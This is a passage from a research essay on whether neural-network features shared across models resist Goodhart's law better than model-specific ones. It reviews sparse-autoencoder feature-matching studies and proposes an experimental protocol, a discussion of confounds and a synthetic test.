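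## How could shared and model-specific features be compared directly?

A direct test would choose shared and model-specific features in advance, optimize inputs equally hard against both, and measure how much of the true concept remains. No published experiment appears to have done this. Crawford and colleagues came close when they sorted successful attacks by whether the same images also misled other networks. But they sorted the attacks after the search, so their results don't show which features a designer should pick as targets.

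### The closest experiments

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared how widely networks share their features with how well attacks on those networks transfer. They gave ResNet-50 classifiers different amounts of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they altered the test photographs by image inversion so that only the features that classifier relied on still indicated the right class. They then showed the altered photographs to a separately trained ordinary classifier, which could classify them accurately only if it used similar features.

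The ordinary classifier got 58% right when the photographs carried the features of another ordinary classifier, 80% when they carried those of a very slightly robust classifier, and 56% when they carried those of the most robust one. A little adversarial training therefore made features much more widely shared.

Slight robustness also made attacks transfer better. When any wrong label counted as a success, attacks built on slightly robust classifiers fooled other networks a little more often than attacks built on ordinary ones. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, the difference was much larger, and attacks built on ordinary classifiers mostly failed. So features that more networks share can also make those networks easier to attack together.

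This doesn't settle the question, because adversarial training changes both how robust features are and how widely networks share them. Springer and colleagues also compared whole classifiers rather than individual features. They judged an attack's success by the labels other networks gave, so attacks that really changed what a picture showed also counted as successes.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did optimize images against individual shared concepts. They found concepts common to three vision models and then, for each model, searched for an image that activates a given concept as strongly as possible. Their search favours natural-looking images because they wanted to see how each model represents the concept. A test of Goodhart's law would have to drop that preference, since it suppresses the failures the test is meant to count.

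### Finding the features of one network

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites the activity $h$ of one layer as a sum of learned directions:

$$h \;\approx\; b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k, \qquad z_k = \max\big(0,\; w_k \cdot (h - b) + \beta_k\big).$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction that feature $k$ adds, and $z_k$ is how active the feature is. The weights $w_k$ and the offsets $b$ and $\beta_k$ are also learned. Training makes the sum match $h$ as closely as possible while keeping most of the $z_k$ at zero. A tree feature would have a $z_k$ that is positive mainly for photographs of trees.

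The result depends on the random numbers that training starts from (the seed). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of one small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They then paired the features one to one so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible on average. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the directions $d_k$ or the weights $w_k$, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

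Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature can still depend on the seed.

Agreement is much higher for small dictionaries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 15 features on sentences from a model's reasoning, and 93.3% of the features matched across five seeds.

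In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature of one SAE, counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface patterns such as a particular string of letters. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

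But the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same part of the space of possible activations, so they were not just noise. Each SAE divided up that part differently, much as two surveyors can map the same field with differently rotated axes. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, SAEs reliably recovered the 80 that pointed in unrelated directions, but the 20 that lay in a common plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring from one SAE to the next. A feature that appears in only one SAE may therefore be an arbitrary mixture of things that every SAE detects.

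Features with matching directions can also differ in what they do. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the effects on the model's output. The second effect closely reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair had effects that close.

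Much of the failure is visible at the layer itself. If two features have directions with cosine similarity $c$, activities with cosine similarity $\rho$ over the same image patches, and a ratio $r$ between the overall sizes of their activities, the relative error from substituting one for the other is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Two equally strong features with nearly the same direction ($c = 0.98$) but only moderately similar activity ($\rho = 0.7$) give an error of 0.63, which is above Li's limit of 0.25 for a pass.

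### Matching features between networks

These figures describe different SAEs trained on the same network. A feature can also be specific to the network, which is what matters for the argument from convergence. To find such features, researchers have to compare networks whose internal axes may be unrelated.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m that differ only in their seeds. At most layers, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activity worse than a constant would. McCann then gave both copies the same text and fitted a single rotation $R$ that brings their activities as close together as possible:

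$$R = \arg\min_{O}\; \lVert A' O - A \rVert,$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are tables of the two copies' activities and $O$ ranges over rotations and reflections. After this one correction, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the copies held much the same information along unrelated axes.

However, individual features matched only partly. Even after the rotation, a feature's activity in the two copies had an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. When features were compared by cosine similarity, at least 99% had matches at the middle layers. This close agreement is hard to reconcile with randomly rotated axes, and it may partly reflect how the SAEs were set up. Comparing how features respond to the same inputs seems much safer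 than comparing their directions.

An early study of matching neurons, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), typically found around 50 concepts common to a set of vision models. Researchers can also train one dictionary for several models from the start. In *SharedSAE* (2026), Ognev, Vasson and colleagues did this for four language models from different families, and the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. A typical feature's activity had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs matched afterwards. But features with the same meaning didn't always have the same effects. Scores for how each feature influences a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

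Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each vision model a private dictionary in addition to one common to all the models. The common dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, the private ones alone 11%, and both together 60%. But training rewards the common dictionary for explaining as much as it can by itself, so this split between shared and model-specific features may partly reflect the training method. Ognev and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their training directly encourages some of the agreement they measure. A fair comparison should therefore find each network's features separately and then match them.

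The choice of networks affects the result too. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) screened candidates before building a common space for five language models in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They tested whether a simple linear map between each candidate and a reference model could identify the same text among 4,096. The candidates they kept scored at least 90%, and those they rejected scored at most 5%. A feature shared by networks selected for compatibility may not be shared by networks in general.

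### A protocol

A direct test could use photographs and about fifty concepts that people can easily check, such as trees, bicycles and staircases.

1. Train thirty networks, with three architectures, two collections of photographs from unrelated sources, and five seeds for each combination.
2. Train five SAEs on each network and keep only the features that recur in all five. This removes features that depend on the SAE's seed and leaves those that belong to the network.
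3. Give each remaining feature a recurrence score, which is the fraction of the other 29 networks that contain a feature with closely correlated responses to the same photographs. If a weighted sum of a few features in another network reproduces the feature, count that as a match, because the other SAE may simply have split it up. Call a feature shared if at least 90% of the networks have a match, and model-specific if at most one does.
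4. For each concept, pair a shared feature with a model-specific one from the same network. The two should detect the concept equally accurately on new photographs and be active equally often. Rescale both to have the same mean and variance.
5. Optimize images against each feature with the same searches, starting points and numbers of steps.
6. Have people who don't know which feature produced an image judge how much of the concept it contains.

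The fourth step may be the hardest. If model-specific features mostly respond to surface patterns, as unstable ones do, few will detect trees as well as a shared feature does. In that case, researchers could train one readout on twenty shared features and another on twenty model-specific features, choosing the two groups so that the readouts are equally accurate.

The fifth step needs several kinds of search because each tests something different. Best-of-$n$ sampling from an image generator, with $n$ from ten to a million, tests selection among fairly ordinary pictures. Gradient ascent that changes each colour value by only a few levels isolates detection error. Gradient ascent from random pixels, with unlimited changes, can produce either trees or detection errors, so it is closest to what an optimizer would do with a learned goal.

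Rendered landscapes would make the sixth step more exact. A search could adjust the camera, lighting, textures and objects in a simulated scene, and the scene file would list every tree. For a pilot with text that takes little compute, researchers could use the nine public copies of Pythia-70m and a concept that a short program can check, such as how deeply brackets are nested.

### Why another network is a poor judge

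Letting another trained network decide whether the optimized images contain trees would favour shared features even if they were no safer, although it would take much less work.

Suppose a search against each feature produces 100 images, 40 of which contain trees. The judge classifies all 40 correctly in both cases. It probably has its own version of the shared feature, so it also accepts half of that feature's 60 failures. It has no version of the model-specific feature and accepts only a tenth of those failures. The judge would count 70 successes for the shared feature and 46 for the model-specific one, although the true figure is 40 for both.

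More judges of the same kind wouldn't help, since agreement between models can't reveal an error they all make. People make mistakes too, but probably not the same ones, so it would be useful to compare their answers with a network's. If shared features have a large advantage when a network judges them and none when people do, the apparent advantage consists of shared errors.

### What each hypothesis predicts

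Gao and colleagues modeled the true value under best-of-$n$ sampling as $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the unoptimized samples, which here are images. Under very weak optimization, the gain depends on how well the feature correlates with the concept, so two equally accurate features should have about the same $\alpha$. If shared features resist Goodhart's law better, they should have a smaller $\beta$.

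For example, let $\alpha = 1$ for both features, with $\beta = 0.20$ for the shared one and $\beta = 0.25$ for the model-specific one.

| Feature | Best of 150 | Best of 1,400 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Model-specific | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

The model-specific feature peaks at about 150 candidates and the shared one at about 1,400. The gap between them starts small and grows with optimization pressure, so a test that stopped at 150 candidates would miss most of it.

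Other hypotheses predict different curves:

- If only accuracy on ordinary photographs matters, the two curves should coincide.
- If convergence removes quirks but not shared errors, the shared feature should do better under weak optimization and then lose its lead once the search finds the shared errors. The results of Crawford and colleagues point this way.
- If networks share features mainly because some patterns are easy to learn, and those patterns are also easy to fake, the shared feature should peak earlier.

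The claim would be refuted if, on average, shared features peaked no later and no higher than their partners under searches strong enough to make both curves fall. If neither curve falls, the test shows only that the search was too weak. The number of concepts matters more than the number of images, because a hundred images optimized against one feature mostly repeat the same failure. If the difference between partners varies across concepts with a standard deviation of 0.5, fifty concepts give a standard error of 0.07, which is small enough to detect an average difference of about 0.2, the gap in the first column of the table.

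### Confounds

The protocol trains networks on two unrelated collections of photographs and counts a feature as shared only if it appears in networks trained on each, so that quirks of one collection are not mistaken for shared features. Researchers could test this precaution by adding a small watermark to the tree photographs in one collection. The half of the networks trained on that collection should learn to use the watermark, and the sorting should not classify the resulting feature as shared. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) also plants a quirk, comparing a model trained to use a pink square in pictures of one kind of duck with a model trained to ignore it.

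Some features are easier to optimize than others. If a hundred gradient steps raise one feature's score by ten standard deviations and another's by two, the first has in one sense come under more pressure, though the searches were equally long. Researchers should therefore compare how strongly the true concept is present both after equal numbers of steps and at equal scores. If shared features do better only after equal numbers of steps, their scores are harder to raise, but a high score is no more reliable as a sign of the concept. That would still help against a weak optimizer, but not against one that can search for longer.

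Selecting features by accuracy creates a subtler bias. Suppose researchers test 10,000 model-specific features on 500 photographs and keep the one that best predicts trees. Even if none of the features is related to trees, the selected feature will have a correlation of about 0.17 with them by chance. If there are fewer shared features to choose from, selection inflates their accuracy less, so a shared feature and its model-specific partner may look equally accurate when they are not. Researchers can remove this bias by measuring the selected features' accuracy again on new photographs.

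Shared features also differ from model-specific ones in ways unrelated to naturalness. Paulo and Belrose found that features common to more SAEs are easier to describe, and Thasarathan and colleagues report that concepts common to more vision models tend to be more important in those models. If researchers chose features first and then named their concepts, the names would fit the shared features better, and people would judge those features more favourably. Choosing the concepts first avoids this. Pairs should also match in importance, measured by how much the network's output changes when researchers remove each feature.

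### A synthetic version

Even a clear result from real networks would not settle whether natural features resist Goodhart's law better, because sharing across models is evidence that a feature is natural but does not prove it. In a synthetic world, researchers can decide which latent variables are natural and vary the conditions one at a time.

Let the latent $\Lambda$ be a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the world consist of nine channels. Each channel contains a noisy reading of the latent and some detail of its own:

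$$X_i = (\Lambda + \varepsilon_i,\; D_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 9.$$

If the noise $\varepsilon_i$ and the details $D_i$ are independent between channels given $\Lambda$, mediation holds exactly, and redundancy depends on the size of the noise. At a standard deviation of 0.1, $\Lambda$ is close to a natural latent because each channel nearly determines it, whereas at 3 a single channel gives little information about it.

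This changes how much a search gains. When the search keeps the best of 1,000 outcomes, a detector that averages all nine readings yields an average true $\Lambda$ of 3.2 with the small noise and 2.3 with the large noise. A detector that reads only one channel yields 3.2 and 1.0. Redundancy in the world therefore protects even a one-channel detector, as long as the noise is normal and the search doesn't tamper with the channels. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* predicts a possibly much stronger effect for heavy-tailed noise, so trying such noise would test how far this protection extends.

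Noise common to all nine channels has a different effect, because the channels then share the sum of $\Lambda$ and that noise rather than $\Lambda$ alone. Networks could then all converge on the correct natural latent and still have the wrong target. Varying the common noise would show how quickly this happens.

The details $D_i$ make it possible to test omission. Suppose the designer cares about $\Lambda + D_1$, and very high or low values of $\Lambda$ use up resources that the detail needs:

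$$D_i = \eta_i - q\,(\Lambda^2 - 1),$$

where $\eta_i$ is independent noise with mean zero. Because $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda^2$ are uncorrelated for a normal distribution, an ordinary check for correlation between the latent and the detail would find nothing. But with $q = 0.25$, a search that measures $\Lambda$ perfectly raises the value to about 1.2 when it keeps the best of 30 outcomes, and lowers it to about −0.8 when it keeps the best of a million. With $q = 0$, the search does no harm to the detail on average, so researchers can separate the effect of omission from that of detection error.

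Finally, researchers could use the synthetic world to separate naturalness from sharing. They would train many networks to predict some channels from the others and control what data each network receives.

| | Most networks learn it | One network learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latent | $\Lambda$ varies in every training set | $\Lambda$ varies in only one training set |
| Quirk | A marker in one channel accompanies high $\Lambda$ in every training set | The marker appears in only one training set |

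If naturalness protects a feature, both features in the first row should fail less than both in the second. If quirks that most networks learn fail as badly as quirks that one network learns, then counting networks is useful only for finding natural latents. Researchers would first have to check that the SAEs recover the planted features, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs often lose features that share a plane.

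The synthetic test would show which properties to measure in real networks, though it can't show that trees or honest answers behave like $\Lambda$. If redundancy predicts resistance in the synthetic world, for example, researchers could hide the left or right half of each photograph, measure how well the remaining half predicts a feature's value, and check whether the most predictable features also hold up best under optimization.
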